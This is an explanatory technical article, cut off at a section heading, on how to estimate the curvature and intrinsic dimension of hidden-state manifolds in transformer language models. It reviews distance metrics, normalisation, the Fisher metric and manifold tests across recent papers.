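# Local curvature of hidden-state manifolds in language models: how to estimate it and what it reveals

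## What curvature means for a language model's hidden states

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. To do this, it represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers, which it revises many times. Each list is a point in a space with one axis per number, so a text becomes a set of points. Researchers can describe the set's shape by asking how many independent directions it occupies, whether it is flat or bent, and whether the route from one point to the next is straight. They use the word "curvature" for several of these properties, although the properties have different definitions and units and sometimes behave in opposite ways on the same text.

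### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each transformer layer has two parts. Attention gathers information from other positions in the text, and then a small feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each position separately. The layer adds the outputs of both parts to the old vector at each position. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state.

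Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, which leads from the embedding to the last layer. The Bau Lab credits Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) with introducing the idea in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. *Curved Inference* (2025) describes the attention and MLP outputs as separate steps and the residual stream as the curve they trace.

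GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model used in much of the research, has 48 layers, and each of its hidden states is a vector of 1,600 numbers. It therefore produces 480 hidden states for a ten-token sentence, which can be arranged in a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token. The model uses the last state in each column to compute its probabilities for the next token.

### Manifold, tangent space and dimension

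A sheet of paper hanging in a room is a manifold, a smooth surface that looks flat up close. A point in the room needs three coordinates, but a point on the sheet needs only two, however the sheet hangs, so the sheet's intrinsic dimension is two. The tangent space at a point on the sheet is like a stiff card that touches the sheet there and matches its slope.

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, hypothesizes that each layer has a hidden-state manifold, a smooth surface that contains every hidden state the model can produce at that layer and has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In six models with hidden states of 768 to 2,048 numbers, each model's intrinsic dimension peaked at between 19 and 22 in the layers after the embeddings, by one of Mabrok's two estimators.

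Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, assume only that a small enough neighbourhood of states lies near one or a few smooth surfaces. They make this weaker assumption because earlier statistical tests found that token embeddings often do not fit a single manifold. It is enough here because curvature is a property of a surface at a point.

### Curvature from inside and from outside

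Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube doesn't change the lengths and angles measured along the paper. The tube therefore has no intrinsic curvature, which is the kind that such measurements can detect. It does have extrinsic curvature, because it bends in the space around it.

A circle of radius R is the simplest case. Moving a distance s along it turns the direction of travel by s/R radians, so its extrinsic curvature, the turning per unit length, is 1/R, which is greater for smaller circles. A circle's intrinsic curvature is zero, as it is for every curve, because length is the only thing that can be measured from within a curve.

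A sphere has intrinsic curvature, which means that measurements made along its surface can detect the curvature. On a globe of radius R, the equator is a circle centred on the North Pole, and its radius measured along the surface is πR/2. A circle of that radius on a flat surface would have a circumference of about 9.9R, but the equator's circumference is only 2πR, or about 6.3R. Intrinsic curvature is also why a sheet of paper can't wrap a ball without creasing.

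The second fundamental form, which is the rate at which the tangent space turns as one moves across the surface, connects the two notions. The stiff card stays parallel to itself as it slides over a flat sheet. On a tube of radius R, it tips at a rate of 1/R as it moves around the tube but does not tip as it moves lengthwise. On a sphere of radius R, it tips at 1/R in every direction. Mabrok estimates the second fundamental form from data by measuring how far the tangent plane rotates between neighbouring hidden states.

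Gauss's equation recovers the intrinsic curvature from the turning. For the surfaces here, the curvature is the product of the card's fastest and slowest tipping rates, which occur in perpendicular directions. This product is 1/R × 0 = 0 for the tube and 1/R × 1/R = 1/R² for the sphere. Scalar curvature, the usual one-number summary, counts each pair of perpendicular directions twice, so it is 2/R² for an ordinary sphere. For a sphere of intrinsic dimension k, it is k(k−1)/R², or 380/R² when k is 20. Two layers may therefore differ widely in scalar curvature just because they differ in dimension.

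Curvature values also depend on the scale of the hidden states. The turning rate of a curve has units of inverse length, and scalar curvature has units of inverse length squared. If one layer's states form the same shape as another's but ten times as large, the turning rate is ten times smaller and the scalar curvature is a hundred times smaller. Readers can't tell from the units alone which kind of curvature an author means. For example, Bernas and colleagues square their extrinsic quantity, so it also has units of inverse length squared.

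### Three objects under one name

The grid of layers and tokens makes it easy to keep apart the three things that papers call curvature.

To estimate neighbourhood curvature, one collects hidden states from many texts at a single layer, picks out those near a given state, and measures how far they depart from a flat patch. Mabrok estimates this kind of curvature.

Token-path curvature is the angle between successive steps along a row of the grid, which is the path formed by the states of successive tokens at one layer. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) introduced this measure to language models in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*.

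Layer-path curvature measures the angle between successive updates to one token's hidden state as it passes through the model's layers. Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, measured it in BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions.

Both path measures are angles, which have no units, so neither is a curvature in the strict sense. Di Sipio and colleagues define curvature in the textbook way, as the rate at which a curve's direction changes per unit of length, but then use the angle as a stand-in. The angle depends on both how curved the path is and how long the steps are. For example, a circle of any radius turns by 10 degrees at each step when cut into 36 equal steps, and by 30 degrees when cut into 12.

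The curvature of a path can be completely different from the curvature of the cloud it runs through. A path can zigzag sharply across a flat sheet, or run straight along the length of the tube, whose surface bends. For a smooth curve lying in a surface, the square of the total turning rate equals the square of the rate forced by the surface plus the square of the rate within the surface. On a globe of radius R, the circle of latitude at 60 degrees has radius R/2, so its total turning rate is 2/R. The globe forces a rate of 1/R, and the rate within the surface is about 1.7/R (the squares, in units of 1/R², are 4 = 1 + 3). The total alone is therefore not enough to work out how much of the turning is due to the surface.

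Real hidden states fit the ideal case even less well. The states of successive tokens may lie so far apart that the straight step between them leaves the surface. Layer paths have a more basic problem, because each state belongs to a different layer and, on Mabrok's hypothesis, each layer has its own surface. Mabrok also notes that individual updates may point out of the manifold. Di Sipio and colleagues still take turning in layer paths as indirect evidence that the representation space is curved, since they argue that the manifold itself can't be observed directly. This inference is weak, because a transformer whose layers added unrelated updates in a perfectly flat space would also produce a bent path. Di Sipio and colleagues themselves point out that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so turns of about 90 degrees are expected by chance.

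The cloud and path measures need separate labels because they can change differently on the same text. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) tracked a cloud measure and both path measures word by word as the model Qwen3-4B processed stories. At the last word of a sentence, the token path and the layer path both became straighter, while the local intrinsic dimension of the cloud rose to its maximum. Local intrinsic dimension is not a curvature, so this is not a direct conflict between two curvatures. Still, reporting only that "the geometry became simpler" at sentence ends would be wrong about the neighbourhood, even though the paths did straighten.

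### Why anyone measures it

The path measure comes from the study of human vision. In 2019 Hénaff and colleagues proposed that the visual system transforms its input so that natural scenes follow straighter paths over time, which would make the next moment easier to predict. They treated each frame of a short video as a point, with pixel brightnesses as coordinates, and measured curvature as the angle between successive steps. They could not observe the corresponding path in perception directly, so they inferred it from how well viewers could tell pairs of frames apart. Natural clips were straighter in perception than in pixels, by a median of 23 degrees. Artificial clips that faded evenly from the first frame to the last were exactly straight in pixels but curved in perception, so the visual system does not simply straighten everything.

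Hosseini and Fedorenko applied this measure to language models, using tokens in place of frames. They did so partly because Hénaff and colleagues had found no straightening in AlexNet, a network trained to classify images, and suspected that it might appear only in systems trained to predict, as language models are. However, *Representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* (Toosi and Issa, 2022) reports straightening in another type of image network, so it may not be unique to systems trained to predict.

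The more sharply a path of hidden states turns, the less accurate it is to predict the next state by adding the last step to the present state. If all steps have the same length and the path turns by an angle θ, the prediction is off by 2 sin(θ/2) step lengths. The error is 0.17 steps for a 10-degree turn and one whole step for a 60-degree turn, which is no better than predicting that the state will stay where it is. Beyond 60 degrees, repeating the last step is less accurate than predicting no change.

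The literal version of this argument is hard to reconcile with the measured curvature. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) describes token-path curvature in early layers as near chance, which is about 90 degrees for unrelated steps. The reductions that Hosseini and Fedorenko plot for GPT-2 XL are roughly 20 degrees at most. On those figures, even in the straightest layers the path turns too sharply for repeating the last step to give a useful forecast. A forecast from several earlier states could do better, and King and colleagues claim only that straightening potentially helps prediction. This leaves the relative claim that the model should be less uncertain where its path bends less.

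Local curvature also matters because many tools for reading or altering hidden states are linear. A linear probe fits one fixed direction along which a property varies. Steering adds the same vector to every state, and linear interpolation places the halfway state at the midpoint of a straight segment. Suppose the states for some feature lie on a circle of radius R. A vector tangent to the circle at one point is perpendicular to it a quarter of the way round, so adding that vector moves one state along the circle and pushes another off it. The midpoint of two opposite states is the centre, which is at distance R from every state the model uses for that feature.

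Straight-line interpolation between nearby states causes only a small error. Mabrok shows that this error grows with the square of the distance between the states, and that the second fundamental form controls its size. For two states 30 degrees apart on a circle of radius R, the midpoint is off by about 3 per cent of R. Measuring along a straight line also underestimates the distance between two states, since the route along the surface is longer, as Bernas and colleagues set out. For opposite points on a circle, the straight line is 36 per cent shorter.

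Linear methods can still find the plane that contains a circle, since two fixed directions are enough to define it. They fail when they rely on a single direction or a fixed step. A circle has no intrinsic curvature, so a measure of intrinsic curvature alone would give zero and miss this problem. Checking whether linear tools are safe to use on a set of hidden states therefore requires the extrinsic curvature.

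## Choosing the hidden states and the distance between them

To estimate curvature, researchers choose a set of hidden states and a rule for measuring the distance between any two of them. Different reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Which vectors to collect

The arrangement of the states changes with depth, so the choice of layer matters. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured how closely the distances between prompt tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree. In ten open-weight models, the resemblance was usually weak in the middle layers and often became much stronger in the final ones. Depth made a clearer difference than model size. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, describe hidden states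 that change direction only slightly in the middle layers, then greatly around the last layer. Including that layer can therefore considerably change a result measured along the path through the layers. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that middle layers often gave better results than the last one on 32 text-embedding tasks, so the last layer isn't an obvious default.

Hidden states can also be normalised or unnormalised. In GPT-2 and most later models, attention and the MLP each read a normalised copy of the residual stream, and the model normalises the last state before computing its probabilities. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) breaks the older method, LayerNorm, into steps. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each coordinate, rescales the resulting vector to length 1, and multiplies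 it by √d, where d is the number of coordinates. For example, (5, 1, 3, 3) becomes (2, −2, 0, 0) after the subtraction and about (1.4, −1.4, 0, 0) after the other two steps, with length √4 = 2. RMSNorm, which many newer models use, skips the subtraction. Both methods usually finish by multiplying each coordinate by a learned weight.

Normalisation puts every state on a sphere of radius √d before applying the learned weights, so it curves flat data. In GPT-2 XL, where d is 1,600, a flat 20-dimensional patch would generally become part of a 20-dimensional sphere of radius 40. Its scalar curvature would be 380/1,600, or about 0.24, regardless of the text.

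Tokenisers split many words into fragments, so a study of words has to reduce several states to one. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last fragment's state can reflect the whole word. Averaging the fragments' states includes the earlier ones, but tends to produce shorter vectors for words with more fragments. For example, the mean of four perpendicular vectors of equal length is half as long as each of them.

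Such a model computes the same states for a text whether the model generated it or a person supplied it, apart from small rounding differences. But a model that always picks its most probable token never produces the improbable continuations found in human writing, so results from prompts may not carry over to generated answers. Chat models also wrap each prompt in marker tokens, which change the context of every later state.

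A token path needs only one text, but a neighbourhood usually needs many, because a single passage supplies too few nearby states. How the texts are combined can change the layer at which a result appears. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared eight models' hidden states for a shared set of nouns with the models' answers in word-association and forced-choice tests. With prompts that focused on a word's meaning, the hidden states best matched the forced-choice answers in early to middle layers. Averaging each word's states over many natural contexts moved the best match to later layers.

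### Vector length and shared directions

The squared Euclidean distance between two vectors x and y is |x|² + |y|² − 2|x||y| cos θ, where |x| is the length, or norm, of x and θ is the angle between them. When lengths vary widely, the distance depends mostly on the difference in length. For example, two vectors of length 10 that point 30 degrees apart are separated by a distance of 5.2, while two vectors of lengths 10 and 30 that point in the same direction are separated by a distance of 20.

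Hidden-state vectors also get longer with depth, and *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) reports that this growth is exponential from layer to layer. If every vector doubles in length and none changes direction, every distance doubles while the shape stays the same.

*Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States*, a 2026 study listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, examined this effect with meaningful prompts, unrelated prompts and prompts made of random tokens. Raw Euclidean distances generally grew with depth for all three types, mainly because the states' lengths grew together. Differences in meaning and topic became visible only under centred cosine distance, which subtracts the average state and then compares directions. The study calls the growth "intrinsic expansion" and treats it as a general property of hidden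 states, but that name is too strong if most of the growth is a shared change of scale. Growing raw distances are not evidence that a model is separating meanings, because they also occur with random tokens.

Dividing all the distances in a layer by their average removes a shared change of scale, but not differences in length between states in that layer. In many models the state at the first position is far longer than the rest. One state of length 3,000 among 99 unrelated states of length 50 would account for about 97 per cent of the variance. In *Geometric Phase Extraction from Transformer Hidden States*, a self-published preprint, Sato (2026) reports that two directions hold 96 per cent of the variance in GPT-2 but only 16 per cent in GPT-1, which normalises the residual stream itself rather than a copy. Sato concludes that the states of models like GPT-2 lie on a roughly two-dimensional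 manifold in the middle layers. The variance figure alone can't establish this, because a few very long vectors would also produce it.

Differences in length can also bend a token path. If three successive states point the same way but have lengths 1, 3 and 1, the path goes out and comes straight back, a turn of 180 degrees. Word frequency can affect curvature in this way, since earlier work that Bernas and colleagues cite found that frequent tokens have shorter embeddings. Bernas and colleagues report that these embeddings also move less during training. In the left-to-right models they tested, log frequency had a correlation of about −0.5 with a token's average distance from its mean position. These results concern embeddings, but they are a reason to match tokens for frequency before comparing curvature at common and rare words.

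Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, tested whether distances between states match differences between the model's predictions. They used versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters and sets of a thousand Wikipedia passages. When they compared states at the full stop ending each passage, both Euclidean distance and angle tracked differences in prediction increasingly well with depth. When they instead used the fourth token from the end, which varies between passages, only angle tracked these differences, and only in roughly the last third of the layers. In some layers, states separated by a greater Euclidean distance had more similar predictions. Shuffling the words of the passages removed any consistent link with angle.

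Haim and McNamee also altered the states while the models did calendar arithmetic, such as finding the month four months after May. In the late layers, turning the last token's state towards the average direction for another answer shifted the prediction, while changing only its length had almost no effect. They suggest that length works like an inverse temperature, making the probabilities sharper or flatter without changing their order. However, these three models apply RMSNorm before computing the probabilities, which almost entirely removes the length of the last raw state.

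A hidden state's length may still carry information about the text. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports that longer states consistently coincide with critical reasoning steps, and that experiments intervening on the states support the link. A researcher who discards length should therefore examine it separately.

Anisotropy distorts comparisons even between states of equal length. If each state is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and an individual part of length 5, all perpendicular to one another, the cosine between two states is 100/125 = 0.8, although their individual parts have nothing in common. Subtracting the shared vector lowers the cosine to 0 but leaves the Euclidean distance unchanged at 7.1. Unequal variance across coordinates, however, does distort Euclidean distance. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 30 and 999 others have standard deviations of 0.5, that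 one coordinate accounts for 78 per cent of the average squared distance.

Researchers disagree about whether to remove anisotropy. They first treated it as a defect because it makes unrelated texts look similar. Bernas and colleagues review later arguments that some measures of anisotropy are unreliable and that the concentration of hidden states in a few directions may help models generalise. The dominant directions may also hold the information under study.

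### Rescaling the states

Scaling every state to length 1 leaves only the angles between states. Like LayerNorm, it also bends flat data onto a sphere, here of radius 1.

Z-scoring subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In the example above, the dominant coordinate would then count no more than any other. Z-scoring can't correct a dominant direction that runs diagonally across many coordinates, but whitening can. Whitening first rotates the axes to the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by variance, and then divides by the standard deviation along each. Euclidean distance between whitened states is called Mahalanobis distance.

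Both methods keep straight lines straight and flat patches flat, but they change the curvature of anything bent. A circle of radius 1 has curvature 1 everywhere. Doubling one axis turns it into an ellipse with curvature 2 at the ends of the long axis and 1/4 at the ends of the short one.

In *Meaning Contracts*, Godoy Ortiz (2026) compared several distances on the same hidden states. The states came from small versions of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Pythia, run on 1,200 sentences expressing 40 meanings in five languages. On raw states, cosine similarity mostly grouped the sentences by language. After removal of at least the four strongest principal components, some layers of every model showed the expected order, with sentences of the same meaning closest, then those on related topics, then those on unrelated topics. Halfway through Llama, removing the top components also raised the share of sentences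 whose nearest neighbour in another language had the same meaning from 0.225 to 0.608, against a chance level of 0.025. In a study of how models represent language identity, removing these components would discard the information being studied.

Whitening gave a different order. Close translations of a sentence were still nearest to it, but freer expressions of the same meaning were farther away than sentences on unrelated topics. This order held in 84 to 100 per cent of layers when Godoy Ortiz averaged the states of each sentence. Whitening shrinks the high-variance directions that separate topics and enlarges the low-variance directions along which paraphrases differ. Both orders correctly describe the states, so "nearby" is meaningful only relative to a stated distance.

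How much the choice of distance matters depends on which token states are used. After Godoy Ortiz removed ten components, Euclidean distance agreed with whitened distance for averaged sentence states, but in three of the four models it mostly did not for the last token's state alone.

Whitening also requires a lot of data. A sample of 1,200 sentences can have variance in at most 1,199 directions, while these models' states have 2,048 to 3,072 coordinates. Whitening most magnifies the directions with the smallest variances, and those variances are the least reliable. Godoy Ortiz therefore kept only the top 128 directions for averaged states and the top 256 for last-token states. When the variances were estimated from sentences with different meanings or topics from the test pairs, close translations remained nearest in all 92 configurations, but the full order held in only 41.

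### A distance drawn from the output probabilities

The distances so far don't depend on how the model uses a state. We can instead call two states close when they lead to similar next-token probabilities. Mabrok proposes doing this with the Fisher information metric, which measures the length of each small step by how much it changes those probabilities.

The unembedding matrix W has one row, w_t, for each token t in the vocabulary. The model computes a score, or logit, for each token from the final normalised state h as w_t·h + b_t, where b_t is a constant. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The log probability of token t, log p_t, is therefore its score minus the logarithm of that sum.

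A small step δ changes the score of token t by w_t·δ. It changes the logarithm of the sum by w̄·δ, where w̄ = Σ p_t w_t is the average row, weighted by probability. Log p_t therefore changes by (w_t − w̄)·δ. The Fisher metric squares this change and averages it over the tokens:

δᵀGδ = Σ p_t [(w_t − w̄)·δ]²

Multiplying out the square gives G = Σ p_t w_t w_tᵀ − w̄w̄ᵀ. The first term equals Wᵀdiag(p)W, where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Since w̄ = Wᵀp, the second term equals WᵀppᵀW, and so

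G = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.

The squared length of a step is the variance of the score changes, with each token weighted by its probability. A step that raises every score by the same amount has length zero, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

With only two tokens, the squared length of a step is p(1 − p)a², where p is the first token's probability and a is the change in the difference between the two scores. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and 0.0099 at (0.99, 0.01), so the same step is about five times shorter at the second pair. It is shorter because it changes the probabilities less. Raising the score difference by 1 raises the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.73 in the first case and from 0.99 to 0.996 in the second.

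This property complicates studies of uncertainty, because distances under the Fisher metric tend to shrink wherever the model is confident, even if the states are no closer together in the original space. If states appear to draw together as next-token entropy falls, the cause may just be the factor p(1 − p). When one token has nearly all the probability, G is close to zero in every direction, and curvature formulas that divide by lengths become unstable.

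*Beyond Scalars* (2026) and *Curved Inference* use a simpler metric, WᵀW, which omits the probabilities. It is the same at every state, so it avoids the shrinkage. However, it counts changes in the scores of tokens that have almost no chance of appearing. It also assigns a large length to a step that raises every score equally, although such a step doesn't affect the output.

Both metrics are hard to interpret in the middle layers because their formulas apply W as if no layers followed. A small step δ at a middle layer changes the final normalised state by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the map from that layer to the final normalised state. The Fisher metric at that layer is therefore JᵀGJ, with G computed from the model's actual output probabilities. Even this corrected metric covers only the prediction at the current position, so it gives no length to information that attention will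 use only at later positions.

The uncorrected metric may still be informative in the middle layers. Xu, in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, tested whether distances there align with the directions the unembedding matrix responds to most strongly. Across ten models, peak alignment was 9 to 24 standard deviations above that for random sets of directions, though the amount of alignment depended on model size. This is a weaker result than a match with the model's predictions. Haim and McNamee found such a match only in the late layers when the tokens varied.

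### Settings to report

Even "layer 5" is ambiguous, because some counts include the embeddings. Godoy Ortiz, for example, lists 29 sets of states for Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers. In Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library, the last set for many models has already passed through the final normalisation, while the earlier sets have not. The table lists these details and the other choices another researcher would need to repeat a measurement, including the chat template, which supplies the marker tokens around a prompt, and the use of a cache. A cache stores results from earlier tokens for reuse and can cause small rounding differences.

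| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, numerical precision, use of a cache |
| Layer | Number, and whether the count starts at the embeddings |
| Extraction point | After attention or after the MLP; before or after normalisation |
| Text | Source, number and length of texts; chat template |
| Generated tokens | Rule for picking each token, including temperature and random seed |
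| Positions | Tokens included; treatment of the first position, marker tokens and split words |
| Neighbourhoods | Number of states, and whether neighbours may come from the same text |
| Rescaling | Centring, unit length, z-scoring or whitening; components removed or kept; data used to estimate them |
| Distance | Formula; for an output-based metric, the probabilities used and the treatment of later layers |

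## Testing for a manifold and estimating its dimension

Curvature is departure from a tangent space, so a researcher needs to know the tangent space's dimension before estimating curvature. The usual procedure takes the k directions in which nearby states vary most as the tangent space and treats the remaining variation as a sign of bending. If states on a flat patch vary equally in 20 directions, setting k to 15 leaves a quarter of the variance and makes the patch look curved. Setting k too high hides real curvature. For example, setting k to 3 for a patch of a sphere in three-dimensional space leaves no remaining variation to measure.

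### The two-nearest-neighbour estimator

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced an estimator that needs only two distances per point. Let r1 and r2 be the distances from a state to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r^d. If the states are evenly spread, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r2 around the state. The probability that it lies within r2/m of the state, so that r2/r1 exceeds m, is therefore (1/m)^d. In two dimensions the ratio exceeds 1.1 for 83 per cent of states, and in 20 dimensions for only 15 per cent.

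It follows that the natural logarithm of r2/r1 averages 1/d. Inverting the average over n states gives the estimate:

d̂ = n / Σ log(r2/r1)

For three states with ratios of 1.02, 1.05 and 1.10, the logarithms are 0.0198, 0.0488 and 0.0953. Their sum is 0.1639, and 3/0.1639 is about 18.

Three states are far too few for a reliable estimate. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) gives an unbiased version of the estimator that replaces n with n − 1, which lowers the estimate here to 12. Its formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 44. With 1,800 states and a dimension near 20, the interval would extend about 1 either side of the estimate if the ratios were independent. They often aren't, because many states can share the same neighbours, but the paper cites evidence that this changes the estimate little.

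### What pushes the estimate up or down

The formula assumes that the density of states is roughly constant out to the second neighbour, but the density can vary over longer distances because it cancels out of the ratio. Bending also has little effect over such short distances. Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.01 from 2,500 points on a two-dimensional sheet rolled into a spiral. Outliers affect the estimate more. On a heavy-tailed 20-dimensional data set, the estimate was 6, and discarding the largest tenth of the ratios raised it to 22.

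In 20 dimensions, halving the spacing between points takes about a million (2^20) times as many points. With a sample of fixed size, the density is therefore less likely to be constant out to the second neighbour in high dimensions, and Denti and colleagues advise treating the estimate as a lower bound.

Noise raises the estimated dimension. Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a spiral curve, whose dimension is 1, and added random noise to all three coordinates. The estimate was 2.99. Nearest neighbours on a densely sampled curve are so close together that noise determines the distances between them.

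Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsamples, which moves the neighbours farther apart. For a flat plane with slight noise in 20 other directions, the estimate levelled off at 2 with about 1,000 points and rose as they added more. A dimension that stays the same over a range of sample sizes is more credible than one estimated at a single size. Denti and colleagues get a similar check without discarding data by comparing the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 20th and 40th.

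Differences in vector length can also inflate the estimate. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, examined the tables in which models store one embedding per token. Two typical embeddings of length ρ are nearly perpendicular and so about 1.4ρ apart, but a very short embedding is only about ρ from each of them. The two nearest neighbours of a typical token are then both short vectors at almost the same distance. The ratio of those two distances is close to 1, so its logarithm is close to 0 and the estimated dimension is very large.

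In the Pythia models, the estimated dimension rose from 27 to 122 as model size increased from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. After Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the vectors, every estimate was between about 10 and 17. Scaling all vectors to the same length had a similar effect. Hidden states also vary in length, so either check is worth running on them.

### Dimension from layer to layer

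Mabrok ran his six models on random passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded the state at every token position. This gave about 1,800 states per layer. He applied two methods to these states: the two-neighbour formula and an older method by Levina and Bickel that uses more neighbours.

| Model | Parameters | Numbers per state | Peak, two neighbours | Peak, more neighbours | Last layer, more neighbours |
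|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

In every model the dimension rose to a peak 40 to 60 per cent of the way through the layers, then fell towards the last one. Even the peak was only 1 to 3 per cent of the number of coordinates.

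The method with more neighbours gave higher values partly because Mabrok averaged its local estimates. Each estimate is an inverse, and the average of the inverses of different positive numbers is larger than the inverse of the numbers' average. The three ratios in the earlier example give separate estimates of 50, 20 and 10, which average 27, while the estimate from all three together is 18.

The peak dimensions given by the two-neighbour estimator are probably too low. In Quemy's tests on artificial data, with groups of at most 800 vectors, the estimates were accurate up to about 15 dimensions and increasingly too low above that. Mabrok's samples are about twice as large, but in 20 dimensions this shortens the spacing between points by only about 3 per cent, so it probably does little to reduce the bias. Because the bias grows with dimension, it would also make the six models look more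 alike than they are, and the narrow range of peaks, from 19 to 22, may be partly due to the method. The fall in dimension towards the last layer is more reliable, since the same bias would make a fall look smaller.

### A direct test on token embeddings

Both estimators give a number for any set of points, even if the points don't lie on a manifold. A test for a manifold has to limit how sharply the manifold can bend, because without a limit a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points. Mathematicians set this limit using the reach, the largest distance from a surface within which every point has a single closest point on the surface. A circle of radius R has reach R, and two parallel sheets a distance s apart have reach s/2.

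Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested the embedding tables of four models. For each token, they counted the other tokens within a radius r as r increased. On a d-dimensional manifold the count grows as r^d, so the log of the count plotted against log r is a straight line of slope d. For example, if doubling the radius raises the count from 10 to 80, the slope is 3. They rejected the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changed significantly at a radius below the assumed reach.

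They also tested the looser hypothesis that the data form a fibre bundle, which can have different dimensions at small and large scales. A long, narrow strip looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from farther away, so its slope falls from 2 to 1. In a fibre bundle, the slope may fall as the radius grows but never rise. It does rise for a point on a flagpole one metre above a lawn, because a ball centred there contains only pole until its radius reaches one metre, and then includes more and more grass.

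| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Share | Fibre bundle rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 0.14% | 19 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0.10% | 1 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 0.12% | 3 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0.11% | 0 |

These shares are less impressive given the significance threshold of 0.001, at which chance alone produces about one false rejection per thousand tests. Robinson and colleagues corrected for multiple testing. If the correction covered the whole vocabulary, even one rejection would be strong evidence, but if it covered only the several tests at each token, the number of rejections would be close to that expected by chance.

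Multiplying each p-value by the number of tokens in its table, a strict correction for multiple testing, still leaves between one and three tokens per model below 0.05. This is good evidence that each table is irregular somewhere, assuming the test is accurate for such tiny probabilities. The evidence that irregular tokens are common is much weaker.

Robinson and colleagues also argue that the tables can't be manifolds because the local dimension varies so much. At small radii, the dimension ranged from 20 to 531 for the middle half of GPT-2's tokens, with a median of 389. Quemy reran their test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens and found that short vectors explained most of the high values. Removing the shortest tenth of the vectors lowered the median from 507 to 41. The number of rejections only fell from three to two, so short vectors don't explain the rejections.

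A rejection at a token can mean that no smooth surface fits there, or that one fits but has a smaller reach than the value used in the test. Both outcomes are bad for curvature measurements, because the curvature near that token is either undefined or very high. Robinson and colleagues set the reach by inspecting graphs for a random sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that it is hard to estimate.

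### Whether context removes the irregularities

Robinson and colleagues argue that context can't persistently smooth out the irregularities in later layers. Let T be the space of token embeddings. A text of w tokens is then a point in T^w, the product of w copies of T, and adding a token multiplies the space by T. Their lemma is that if a product and one of its two factors are manifolds, the other factor is a manifold too. So if T is not a manifold, the spaces for two consecutive text lengths, T^(w−1) and T^w, can't both be manifolds. The lemma fails for some exotic spaces, such as one that R. H. Bing described in the 1950s, but it holds for smooth surfaces in ordinary coordinates.

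However, T^w describes embeddings before the model processes them, and the layers could still merge or flatten parts of it. A further theorem shows that a "generic" transformer, meaning all but exceptional cases, maps T^w into its output without merging or tearing anything. This requires the output to contain more than 2wd/ℓ vectors but no more than w, where d is the dimension of a manifold that contains T and ℓ is the number of coordinates per vector. With the paper's estimates for Mistral7B (d = 48 and w = ℓ = 4,096), at least 97 output vectors are needed. Neighbourhood curvature concerns single hidden states, and by the same formula one vector is enough only for texts of up to 42 tokens. The theorem also doesn't show that any particular trained model is generic. It makes it plausible that irregularities persist through the layers, but doesn't establish that they do in the hidden states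 researchers measure.

### Spaces made of pieces

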